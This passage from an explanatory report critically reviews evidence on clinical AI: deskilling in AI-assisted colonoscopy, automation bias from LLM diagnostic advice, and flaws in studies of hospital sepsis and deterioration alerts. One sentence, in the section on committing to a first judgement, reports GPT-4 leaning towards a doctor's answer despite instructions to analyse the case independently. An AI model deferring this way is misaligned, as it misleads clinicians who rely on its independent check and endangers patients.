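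Two later studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The interval for their odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 from the Polish study.

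The Norwegian team thinks both results may be correct. In Poland, endoscopists were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while in Norway the AI had been removed. A loss of attention might therefore fade once endoscopists stop using the tool. However, *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 endoscopists who worked both with and without AI during the same period. In examinations without AI, those with high detection rates kept improving and those with low rates did not change. Because this design is closer to the Polish one, the findings count against the Norwegian explanation, though three years of ordinary learning could hide a small loss.

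The evidence so far doesn't show that trainees are more vulnerable, though they may be, since they might never build the skill. Seven less experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, and the difference between the first and last figures disappeared after adjustment. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a moderate change.

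If unaided skill does fall, trials would also overstate the benefit of the tools. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If using AI had lowered the unaided rate by the six points seen in Poland, most of that eight-point difference would reflect lost skill. Nobody has shown that this happened, and many of the endoscopists in those trials may have used AI little beforehand. A reader can check whether the same doctors worked in both arms of a trial.

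### Explanations, confidence signals, training and a first judgement

Explanations do not always help doctors catch a model's mistakes, although vendors often say they do. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts a randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. Citations can also lead doctors to accept wrong advice. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought that a cited source supported CORA kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, while those who saw no support kept it in 23 of 25. Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, so part of this gap may arise because doctors who already found the answer convincing were more likely to see support for it. When CORA was right, citations helped, raising the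 share of doctors who took its advice from 34% to 77%.

The way AI advice is explained may affect how clinicians use it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, while those who saw the list did not score significantly higher. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those with the reasoning.

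However, GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Its first choice was right in 16 of the 20 cases with reasoning, 15 with the answer alone and 13 with the list. When the team kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of the reasoning disappeared. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from better answers rather than from doctors checking the logic.

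Confidence signals did better in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both signals, the trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Planted errors are also easy for other models to catch. Models may share real errors because developers train them on similar text, and the light would then be green when it should be red.

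It isn't clear how much training helps. The 44 physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so training may still have reduced their errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 physicians that can't show the effect of training either, because all of them had received it.

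Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice is a popular safeguard. In Everett and colleagues' trial, overall scores were similar whether doctors answered first or consulted the AI first, but those who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so the trial mostly tested whether doctors take good advice, and committing first might still protect them against bad advice. But the doctors who used CORA always answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that GPT-4 leaned towards the doctor's answer when it received that answer along with the case, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. Software that lets the model finish its own analysis before it receives the doctor's answer would avoid this.

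### What written cases leave out

In a written case, someone has already questioned the patient, chosen the relevant facts and put them in order. The doctor has no other patients waiting and knows a mistake will harm no one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models have used such cases. It instead tested spoken consultations in which AI suggestions arrived while physicians were still gathering information, and it too found signs of over-reliance.

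Experiments that plant errors in a model's advice also make them far more common than a hospital would tolerate. The number of patients at risk depends on how often the model is wrong and how often doctors accept its errors. If a model is wrong in half of 1,000 cases and doctors accept a quarter of the errors, 125 decisions will be wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of those cases and doctors accept half of the errors, 25 decisions will be wrong. Doctors may well accept a larger share when errors are rare, because a long run of good suggestions gives them little reason to check the next one. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore overstate the number of wrong decisions and understate the share of errors that doctors accept.

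In studies of live care, researchers can observe behaviour over months, but they seldom know which advice was right. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. A statistical test detected no difference between the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot and those of other doctors. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored them.

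Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all. Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya likewise left fewer of AI Consult's red alerts unresolved over time.

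When radiologists start rejecting fewer of an AI's flags, they may have learned to trust a good tool, or they may have stopped checking it. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags are correct. Radiologists who reject 30 must be rejecting at least 15 correct flags, and those who reject 12 must be accepting at least 3 false ones. If only 70 of every 100 flags are correct, radiologists who reject 12 are accepting at least 18 false ones. A hospital can find out which is happening by having specialists reread a sample of scans with accepted and rejected flags, without seeing the AI's output.

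## Before-and-after studies of hospital warning systems

Staff can act on every alert from a warning system and still not save any lives. The cheapest way for a hospital to look for a benefit is to compare its death rates before and after it introduced the system.

Researchers made this comparison at Harris Health, which runs the public hospitals in Houston, Texas, after it replaced an older sepsis alert with Epic's. While the old alert was in use 11% of patients died, compared with 8% under Epic's, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for unvaccinated patients with COVID-19.

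A modest change in the mix of patients can produce such a fall. Suppose 30% of unvaccinated COVID-19 patients die, compared with 7% of all other patients. If these patients make up 17% of the total in the first period and 4% in the second, the overall death rate falls from about 11% to about 8%, even though nobody's care has changed.

There is also little reason to expect fewer deaths from the alerts themselves, because both systems had a positive predictive value of about 8%. Staff got 11 or 12 false alerts for every true one. If Epic's alert had helped by catching more cases or catching them sooner, some of the difference should have remained after the adjustment.

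Harris Health's hospitals had a sepsis alert in both periods, so the result suggests only that switching to Epic's alert made little difference to deaths there. It can't show whether either alert was better than none.

### Why deaths can fall when the tool does nothing

At Harris Health, the mix of patients changed between the two periods, and the researchers could correct for this only because they knew who was unvaccinated. Hospitals can adjust for age and recorded illnesses fairly easily, but their records often lack whatever made one year's patients sicker than the next year's.

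Death rates also follow general trends. A hospital that installed a tool in 2022 or 2023 was comparing pandemic years with the recovery. *Optimizing and Sustaining Clinical Outcomes in 88 US Hospitals Post-Pandemic* describes a hospital group where the ratio of actual deaths to those expected from patients' condition fell from 0.97 in 2021 to 0.74 in 2023. Mass General Brigham counts more than 1,400 fewer deaths than expected at its main teaching hospitals from January 2023 to December 2024. Both organisations credit their own quality programmes, but neither result separates the programmes' effects from the background trend. A hospital that had started using an AI tool in those years and seen a similar fall could have credited the tool just as confidently.

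Hospitals often introduce a warning system alongside other changes, such as training for nurses or a standard set of orders for septic patients, and a before-and-after study measures their combined effect. That result is useful to a hospital that plans to copy the whole programme, but a hospital that buys only the software may get none of the benefit.

Hospitals also tend to buy a tool after an unusually bad period. Suppose the sepsis death rate at one hospital averages 20% over the long run but varies by chance between 17% and 23% from year to year. After a year at 23%, the managers buy an alert. The most likely rate for the next year is about 20%, so the hospital can expect a relative fall of about 13% even if the alert has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is strongest when the "before" period is short.

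The last explanation is that staff start counting milder cases as sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die, so mortality is 20%. Alerts then lead staff to label another 50 milder patients as septic, who would previously have been recorded as having pneumonia or a urinary infection, and one of them dies. The hospital now records 21 deaths among 150 patients, or 14%. Recorded mortality has fallen by almost a third, even though the same 21 people would have died under the old labels.

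Sepsis is especially open to this problem because it has competing definitions. Biesack (2026), in *Beyond the Alert*, reports that sepsis cases in Massachusetts hospitals have more than tripled in a decade, and asks how much of the rise comes from more illness and how much from changes in documentation. A reader can check for relabelling by looking at deaths among all the hospital's patients, a figure that doesn't depend on who is diagnosed with sepsis. If the number of sepsis cases jumps when the alert arrives and the sepsis death rate drops, the new cases were probably milder.

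### RWJBarnabas: 23,132 high-risk patients

In July 2026, the journal NEJM AI published one of the largest before-and-after studies of a warning system, from RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey. The system uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 sends an alert to the phones of the rapid response team, a small group of staff who come to the bedside of a patient in trouble. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the software holds back the alert if the patient is already in intensive care or receiving comfort care.

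In a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported that the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced a warning system. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The hospital group's headline result is an 18% reduction in the "risk-adjusted odds" of dying in hospital, meaning the team corrected for measured differences between earlier and later patients. Pennic reported this as an 18% cut in mortality, but odds and death rates are different measures. A death rate of 23.1% corresponds to odds of 0.30. Odds 18% lower than that are about 0.25, or a death rate of 19.8%. The adjusted fall is therefore about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 before adjustment. Roughly a quarter of the raw improvement came from differences in the patients,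 and the remaining 3.3 points would still include the effect of any differences that the records didn't capture.

Adjusting for patients' risk does not account for reforms that reached every patient in the later period, and RWJBarnabas made several. Cheney (2024), in *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%*, describes a drive to lower mortality that began as the group came out of the pandemic. It included a separate sepsis alert with standard orders, a review of deaths at each hospital, and work on ventilator care, staffing and beds in intensive care. Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, quotes the group's chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, as saying that the hospitals also reorganised their rapid response teams so that a full team was available at all hours. This helps patients who collapse at night whether or not an algorithm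 sends an alert.

Deaths were already falling before most of the group's hospitals had the alerts, which suggests that these reforms, or the general recovery from the pandemic, contributed to the decline. Becker's reports that the group piloted the index at its flagship hospital in May 2023, tried it at three more later that year and switched it on everywhere in March 2024. In June 2024, Anderson told Cheney that mortality across the group had fallen by 20% over the previous two years. For nearly all of that time, most of the hospitals did not have the alerts. The 20% covers all patients and may have been calculated differently from the journal's figure, so the two can't be subtracted from each other.

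In every 1,000 high-risk stays, 122 more patients got a rapid response call than before, and about 33 fewer died by the adjusted estimate. If the extra calls explained the whole fall in deaths, more than one in four of them would have saved a life. That seems too high for a visit that usually ends with the patient staying on the same ward. Earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway may account for part of the benefit, and better care after the call and the other reforms probably account for some too.

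The high-risk group might also have changed. The score depends partly on vital signs and nursing assessments, and staff who know that a score matters may record these more often. More frequent readings give each patient more chances to cross 60 briefly, which would bring less severely ill patients into the group. Dividing all deaths in the 11 hospitals by all admissions would avoid this problem. Deaths after discharge matter too, since in-hospital mortality can fall if more dying patients go to a hospice or home.

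Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, and his colleagues think the benefit probably came from a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the response teams. O'Mahony said it was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". This explanation is reasonable, and it means the study can't show what the index would do in another hospital without the round-the-clock teams.

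Earlier accounts of the same programme were less careful. Becker's reported a 15% relative fall in inpatient mortality and about 100 lives saved, six months after the full launch and before peer review. The American Hospital Association's *RWJBarnabas Health & Rutgers Health* (2025) credited the tool with an "18.6% reduction in mortality". In the journal paper, 18.6% is the death rate after the launch and the raw relative fall is 19.5%, so someone may have mistaken the death rate for the reduction.

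### Control wards in Lausanne

A control group from the same years deals with some of these problems. If deaths fall only on the wards that got a programme, a general trend is a less likely explanation.

Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland began introducing a sepsis programme in November 2021. The programme trained nurses and doctors, gave them a standard set of tests to order when they suspected sepsis, and had specialists review the suspected cases. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues, 2026) compared 97,559 stays that passed through the programme's wards with 25,851 stays on control wards.

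The AI part is a model called HERACLES. After each patient goes home, it estimates whether they had sepsis, so it can't have warned staff during the patient's stay. Its results feed dashboards that show each ward how it is doing. Any lives saved came from the training, the standard orders and this feedback. A reader told only that the system was "AI-powered" would probably assume it sent alerts.

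HERACLES also gave the researchers a count of sepsis that did not depend on what doctors wrote down. Among stays spent entirely on programme wards, the share with a sepsis diagnosis code rose from 1.55% to 3.58% between 2020 and 2024, while the share flagged by HERACLES rose only from 4.28% to 5.16%. Most of the extra coded cases were therefore patients whom the hospital would previously have treated without the label. Measuring deaths among coded patients would have been misleading, because the later figures would have included more mild cases. Hospitals also have a financial reason to code more sepsis. The Lausanne team estimates that the rise in coding from 2022 to 2023 was worth 250,000 Swiss francs.

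Among flagged patients on programme wards, deaths in hospital fell from 20.5% to 15.3%, and deaths within 90 days fell from 33.0% to 26.1%. The fall in 90-day deaths shows that patients were not simply dying elsewhere soon after discharge. Among flagged patients on control wards, deaths in hospital rose from 6.5% to 11.7%, a change that was not statistically significant.

This is better evidence than a single before-and-after figure, but the control wards are a poor match. They treat bone and joint, heart, brain and cancer patients, and at the start their flagged patients died at about a third of the rate of those on the programme wards. Despraz and colleagues acknowledge that the different illnesses prevented a proper comparison. The rise from 6.5% to 11.7% also rests on few deaths, going from about 14 a year to about 22 if the control stays were spread evenly over the five years.

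The team estimated how the odds of death changed with each calendar year from 2020 to 2024, after allowing for age, sex and other illnesses, but did not test whether deaths dropped when the programme started. Most medical wards joined in 2022 and the emergency department in June 2023, so a steady decline that began in 2020 would have produced much the same result.

Rough estimates suggest that the programme's effect on total deaths was smaller than the headline percentages imply. For every 10,000 stays spent entirely on programme wards, deaths among flagged patients fell from about 88 to 79, based on the share of patients flagged and their death rate. That is a fall of 10%, compared with 26% in the flagged patients' death rate, because HERACLES flagged more patients in the later years. Deaths among unflagged patients rose from about 82 to 86, so the total hardly changed. The results were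 better for the larger group of stays that passed through a programme ward at any point. There the flagged share stayed the same and deaths among flagged patients fell from about 205 to 164 per 10,000 stays, though deaths among the others rose from about 110 to 128. These estimates ignore changes in patients' age and health, and the paper's overall death rates are somewhat higher than they imply.

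### Interrupted time series in English hospital trusts

A hospital without a suitable control group can compare its results with its past trend. In an interrupted time series, researchers plot the monthly death rate for years before the hospital introduced the tool, extend that trend into the later period and check whether the actual rate departs from it.

Suppose the death rate among patients with serious infections falls by half a percentage point a year, from 20% to 18% over the four years before a hospital introduces an alert and then to 17% two years after. The average is 19% before the alert and 17.5% after, so simply comparing the averages would suggest that the alert reduced the death rate by about 8%, relative to the earlier average. A time-series analysis extends the earlier trend, which also reaches 17% after two years, so it would find no effect.

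*Digital innovation in healthcare* applied this method to the records of 718,000 patients at four English hospital trusts from 2010 to 2020. The trusts screened for sepsis in different ways. One used a paper form, and another introduced electronic records without a screening tool, which helps separate the effect of the alert from that of the new record system. Before any adjustment, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the change. After the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the reduction was significant in two of the three trusts that introduced screening tools.

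The wider project behind this work had a weaker result. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) found that mortality fell at all four trusts after they introduced digital screening. But when the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, patterns of admission and the existing trend together, only one trust had a statistically significant fall linked to the alerts. Even if none of the alerts worked, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the four trusts showed a significant fall. The alerts at the other three may also have had effects that were too small to detect.

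The difference between two trusts out of three and one out of four shows how much the results depend on the researchers' choices. A time series analysis assumes that the old trend would have continued without the alert, and analysts can reasonably disagree about the shape of that trend or which patients to include. If staff adopt an alert over many months, the trend has no sharp break. If a trust opens a new emergency outreach team in the same month as the alert, the change in the trend combines the effects of both.

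Another reason the English study is a weak guide to current AI tools is that its alerts used simple algorithms. A more accurate model might do better, but interviews from the project suggest that hospital conditions also matter. Alerts worked better on general wards than in intensive care, when outreach teams were on call day and night, and when the alerts didn't compete with several other alert systems. In two of the trusts, mortality fell more among older patients than among younger ones.

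### A developer's report of 39.5% fewer deaths

The company that developed one sepsis algorithm reported a far larger effect than any of these studies. It compared outcomes at nine US hospitals in 2017 and 2018 and found 39.5% fewer deaths in hospital, 32.3% shorter stays and 22.7% fewer readmissions with the tool. The algorithm used vital signs and age, and phoned staff when a patient's score passed a threshold chosen by each hospital. The analysis covered 17,758 patients with at least two of four common signs of inflammation, such as a high temperature or a fast heartbeat.

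Five of the nine hospitals had no data from before the tool arrived, so the researchers used the first month with the tool as their "before" period. They argue that this makes the benefit look smaller, since the alerts were already running. That would be true if nothing else differed between the first month and the later ones. But chance and season can affect a single month's results. For a hospital that switched on the alerts in January, the study would have compared winter with the rest of the year.

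The researchers repeated the analysis at three hospitals that had at least a month of earlier data, and the death rate fell by 42.5%. This answers the objection about the missing baselines, but those hospitals had only 971 eligible patients in the earlier period, compared with 10,646 afterwards. If 5% of the 971 had died, that would be about 49 people, and chance alone could easily have made it 35 or 62.

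Both analyses compared the two proportions without adjusting for age, illness or existing trends, and no hospital without the tool served as a control. The researchers also left out months with fewer than five alerts, which affected three hospitals. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept those months. The researchers had data on deaths for six of the nine hospitals.

The size of the result is itself a reason for doubt. Even if half of the patients in this group who died had sepsis, compared with one in three across American hospitals, the alerts would have had to prevent almost four in five of the sepsis deaths to cut all deaths in the group by 39.5%, including deaths among patients who arrived gravely ill and whom doctors were already treating. In the English trusts, the odds of death fell by 5% to 12% before any adjustment.

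Averaging the results of many before-and-after studies reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a falling trend or of newly counted mild cases, because these push most of the studies in the same direction. This limit applies to *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis* (Joshi, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2019), a review of digital sepsis alerts that included only studies with clear periods before and after the alert.

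## Warning systems compared within the same period

Comparing patients treated in the same months removes the background trend that distorts many before-and-after studies. Researchers still need two groups that differ only in whether the warning system affected their care. They can use hospital records to compare patients whose alerts staff answered quickly with patients whose alerts staff answered late or not at all.

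### Prompt and late answers to a sepsis alert

The best-known comparison of this kind is of TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the version in use alerts only after it detects a sign of organ damage. A clinician then opens the alert and records whether the patient seems to have sepsis. Clinicians did this for 89% of alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

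In 2022 the Johns Hopkins team reported that TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The finding about deaths comes from about 1% of them, the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of these patients. For the other 2,657 they dismissed it, confirmed it later or never answered it. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alerts were confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

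All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study can't show what happens when a hospital switches TREWS on. Nobody assigned patients to either group, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 article, describes the study as a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality.

The main problem is that staff choose whom to respond to. The same problem made the AI stethoscope look effective among the patients GPs examined. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert at once, and would have ordered antibiotics without it. If staff hurry to the patients closest to death, the bias can instead make the warning system look less effective than it is.

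Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed how large this bias could be by inventing an alert that could not help anyone. Using old records from two emergency departments, they simulated repeated coin flips from each patient's arrival and counted the first head as an "alert". They treated a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis. They put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L at the time of the alert in the "answered" group, and everyone else in the other group. In one department, 3.3% of the "answered" patients died, compared with 6.4% of the others. In the second, 3.6% and 5.1% died. The difference disappeared once the team adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result.

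In reply, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*, argued that doctors would ignore an alert that went off at random. In their data, doctors had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 74% of patients whose alerts were answered promptly and 65% of the others, a much smaller gap than in the simulation, where every "answered" patient had a result. For blood cultures, the figures were 70% and 51%. When the team repeated its analysis with these orders, the time of day and how busy the unit was included, the difference in deaths shrank from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

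The reply shows that the coin-flip simulation exaggerated the bias. But the apparent benefit shrank by about a sixth when the team added a few rough signs of suspicion, and a doctor can be worried about a patient before ordering anything. Both sides also have a commercial interest. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded a start-up, Healcisio, and Suchi Saria founded Bayesian Health, which sells technology based on TREWS.

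Another check on the 2.7-point reduction is whether faster treatment could explain it. Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) found that patients whose alert was confirmed promptly had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner. *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* covers 104,248 adults with suspected infection at five hospitals. Among patients treated within six hours, each hour of delay was associated with 7% higher odds of death in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, but the researchers found no such link in sepsis without shock. The relative and absolute reductions for TREWS imply a death rate of about 18% in the comparison group. Even if all of those patients had been in shock, antibiotics 1.85 hours earlier would have lowered that rate by only about 1.8 points. Fluids and closer monitoring may also have helped, but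 differences between the patients probably account for some of the 2.7 points.

### Patients who die before anyone can respond

DeepCARS, made by the South Korean company VUNO, uses four vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers its use at Inha University Hospital in 2023, where 2,906 of 35,627 admissions triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours. The paper calls these patients the "guided" group and the other 1,497 "usual care", although staff could see the alerts for both groups.

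In the guided group, 15 patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 31 (2.07%) in the other group. After adjustment, the risk was 46% lower in the guided group, with an interval from 12% to 80%. In the guided group 24 patients died in hospital, compared with 41 in the other group.

Patients counted in the guided group only if they survived until staff came. A patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had reassessed them, counted as usual care even if a nurse was on the way. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Suppose reassessment has no effect and 10 of the 46 arrests happen before staff reach the patient. All 10 go into the usual-care group. If the other 36 split in proportion to the size of the groups, the guided group has 17 or 18 arrests and the usual-care group has 28 or 29. Those are rates of 1.2% and 1.9%, so the bias alone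 would produce most of the difference the team found.

The survival curves have the same fault. Follow-up started at the alert for usual-care patients but at the response for guided patients, so the hours between alert and response appear in only one curve. A fairer analysis would start 24 hours after the alert in both groups and follow only patients who had not yet had an arrest.

Whether a patient got a response also depended on the time and day, because the hospital's rapid response team worked only from 7am to 6pm on weekdays, about a third of the week. The researchers say that many usual-care patients were admitted outside those hours. Fewer staff are available for other care at night and at weekends too. The researchers had meant to adjust for patients' other illnesses but couldn't collect the data. They calculated that an unmeasured factor would need to be strongly linked to both response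 and arrest (a risk ratio of about 3 with each) to explain the result away. That calculation doesn't account for early arrests that the design put in the wrong group.

Several of the same researchers, some of them VUNO employees, later used a design that does not depend on who got a response. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared all 164,761 eligible admissions at three smaller hospitals, which had no rapid response teams and switched DeepCARS on at different dates. Arrests were 21% lower with the tool, and deaths in hospital were 15% lower.

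This avoids immortal time bias but again mixes the tool's effect with the trend over time, because the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year and most of the "before" patients came from 2022 and 2023. The pattern of results fits a general trend as well as it fits an effect of the tool. Arrests fell significantly only in cardiology, while deaths fell most in lung medicine (by 38%), as the pandemic receded. When the team matched patients within the same hospital and year, deaths were still 29% lower, but the fall in arrests, the event the model predicts, was no longer significant. A randomised trial of DeepCARS is under way.

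### Patients just above and just below the threshold

A regression discontinuity study uses the alert threshold to find comparable patients. Suppose a hospital sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 60. Patients who score 59 and 61 are about equally ill, since a single pulse reading could account for the difference, but only the second triggers the alert. Researchers plot the share of patients with a bad outcome against the score. They fit one line to the data below 60 and another to the data above it, then measure the gap between the lines at 60. If the alert does nothing, the risk should rise smoothly through the threshold, so a sudden drop there is evidence that the alert helped.

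The method fails if something else changes at the same score, such as a rule that gives patients who score over 60 an extra nurse whether or not the alert goes off. It also fails if staff can move a patient across the threshold by repeating a reading. Researchers can check for the first problem by testing whether patients' age or other illnesses change abruptly at the threshold.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method to the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medical wards of an American academic hospital. An alert prompted nurses and doctors to follow an agreed routine together. The outcome was any escalation, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The analysis used 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted. At the alert threshold, the risk of escalation was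 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert (interval 0.8 to 20.1), and patients' measured characteristics did not change abruptly there.

That is about one fewer escalation for every ten patients, but the interval runs from one in five to one in 125. The result applies to patients close to the threshold. A patient who scores 90 is obviously ill, so staff may learn nothing new from the alert, and one who scores 20 will rarely need help. A hospital that sets a much lower threshold would alert staff to a different kind of patient, for whom the effect could be smaller.

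The choice of outcome also matters. A change in the number of rapid response calls can't show whether patients did better, because staff decide when to call the team. A nurse and a doctor who have just discussed a patient may see no need to call it, so escalations can fall even if the patient is no better off. At RWJBarnabas, where the same index alerted the rapid response team directly, calls rose by about half.

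### CONCERN: a trial with 74 hospital units

Random assignment removes the need to find comparable patients in the records. The largest randomised trial of a machine-learning deterioration score tested CONCERN, which Columbia University researchers and colleagues built from nurses' record-keeping. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient check on them more often and write more notes, sometimes before the patient's vital signs change. The model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, updated hourly.

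Clinicians' own suspicion made Epic's first sepsis model look more accurate than it was. CONCERN uses that suspicion deliberately, because the doctor who can change the treatment may not know that a nurse is worried.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals, 37 to the icon and 37 to usual care. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the death rate was 0.55% on units with the icon and 0.95% on the others. The adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon (interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Clinician calculates from the two death rates that the system must be used for 250 patients to prevent one death. The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate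 to Save Lives*.

The raw death rates exaggerate the effect because, by chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the icon group had nine, and patients are more likely to die in intensive care. The adjusted figure allows for this, and applying it to the usual-care death rate gives about one death prevented for every 300 patients.

The trial counted a death only if it was the first bad event in the analysis. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later counted as a transfer. Such transfers were 24.9% more common with the icon. Earlier intensive care may have prevented some deaths, but the extra transfers would also have moved others out of the count. The adjusted result implies about 100 fewer deaths among the 33,024 stays with the icon. If 3% of those stays would have included an unplanned transfer anyway, a 25% rise would add about 250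 transfers. If a fifth of the additional patients transferred later died, about 50 deaths would be missing from the total. Comparing all deaths in hospital, whatever happened first, would show whether the icon reduced mortality.

Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the trial's events. Doctors often discuss these orders when they realise that a patient is getting worse. If the icon led to earlier discussions, more dying patients would have been excluded from the icon group than from the other group.

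Patients also moved between units, so the team replaced its planned comparison of units with one of individual patients and credited each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. This is reasonable but departs from a strict intention-to-treat analysis. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* repeats the reported 11.2% reduction in length of hospital stay, but the preprint's adjusted ratio of 0.914 is a reduction of 8.6%.

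CONCERN probably did some good, since assignment was random and the confidence interval for the reduction in deaths is far from zero. But a reduction of more than a third is surprisingly large for a coloured icon that nobody had to respond to, so the result needs a second trial.

### SCREEN: a simple rule in five Saudi hospitals

In the SCREEN trial, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler alert that uses no machine learning. The software warns nurses and doctors when a patient has at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

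SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, a type of cluster-randomised trial. Every ward starts without the tool, and groups of wards switch it on in random order until all have it. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes nine groups of five wards and ten two-month periods. On wards that had not yet switched it on, the tool ran in silent mode, so the researchers knew which patients would have triggered an alert.

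The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and covered 60,055 patients. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, 3.2% of patients on wards with the alert died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards without it. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (confidence interval 7% to 23%).

Both results can be right, because in a stepped-wedge trial most patients with the alert come from the later months. In the invented figures below, the alert cuts deaths by 15% in every period, while a pandemic makes the later months deadlier.

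| | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Early months | 270 deaths in 9,000 patients (3.0%) | 26 deaths in 1,000 patients (2.6%) |
| Late months | 40 deaths in 1,000 patients (4.0%) | 306 deaths in 9,000 patients (3.4%) |
| Whole trial | 310 deaths in 10,000 patients (3.1%) | 332 deaths in 10,000 patients (3.3%) |

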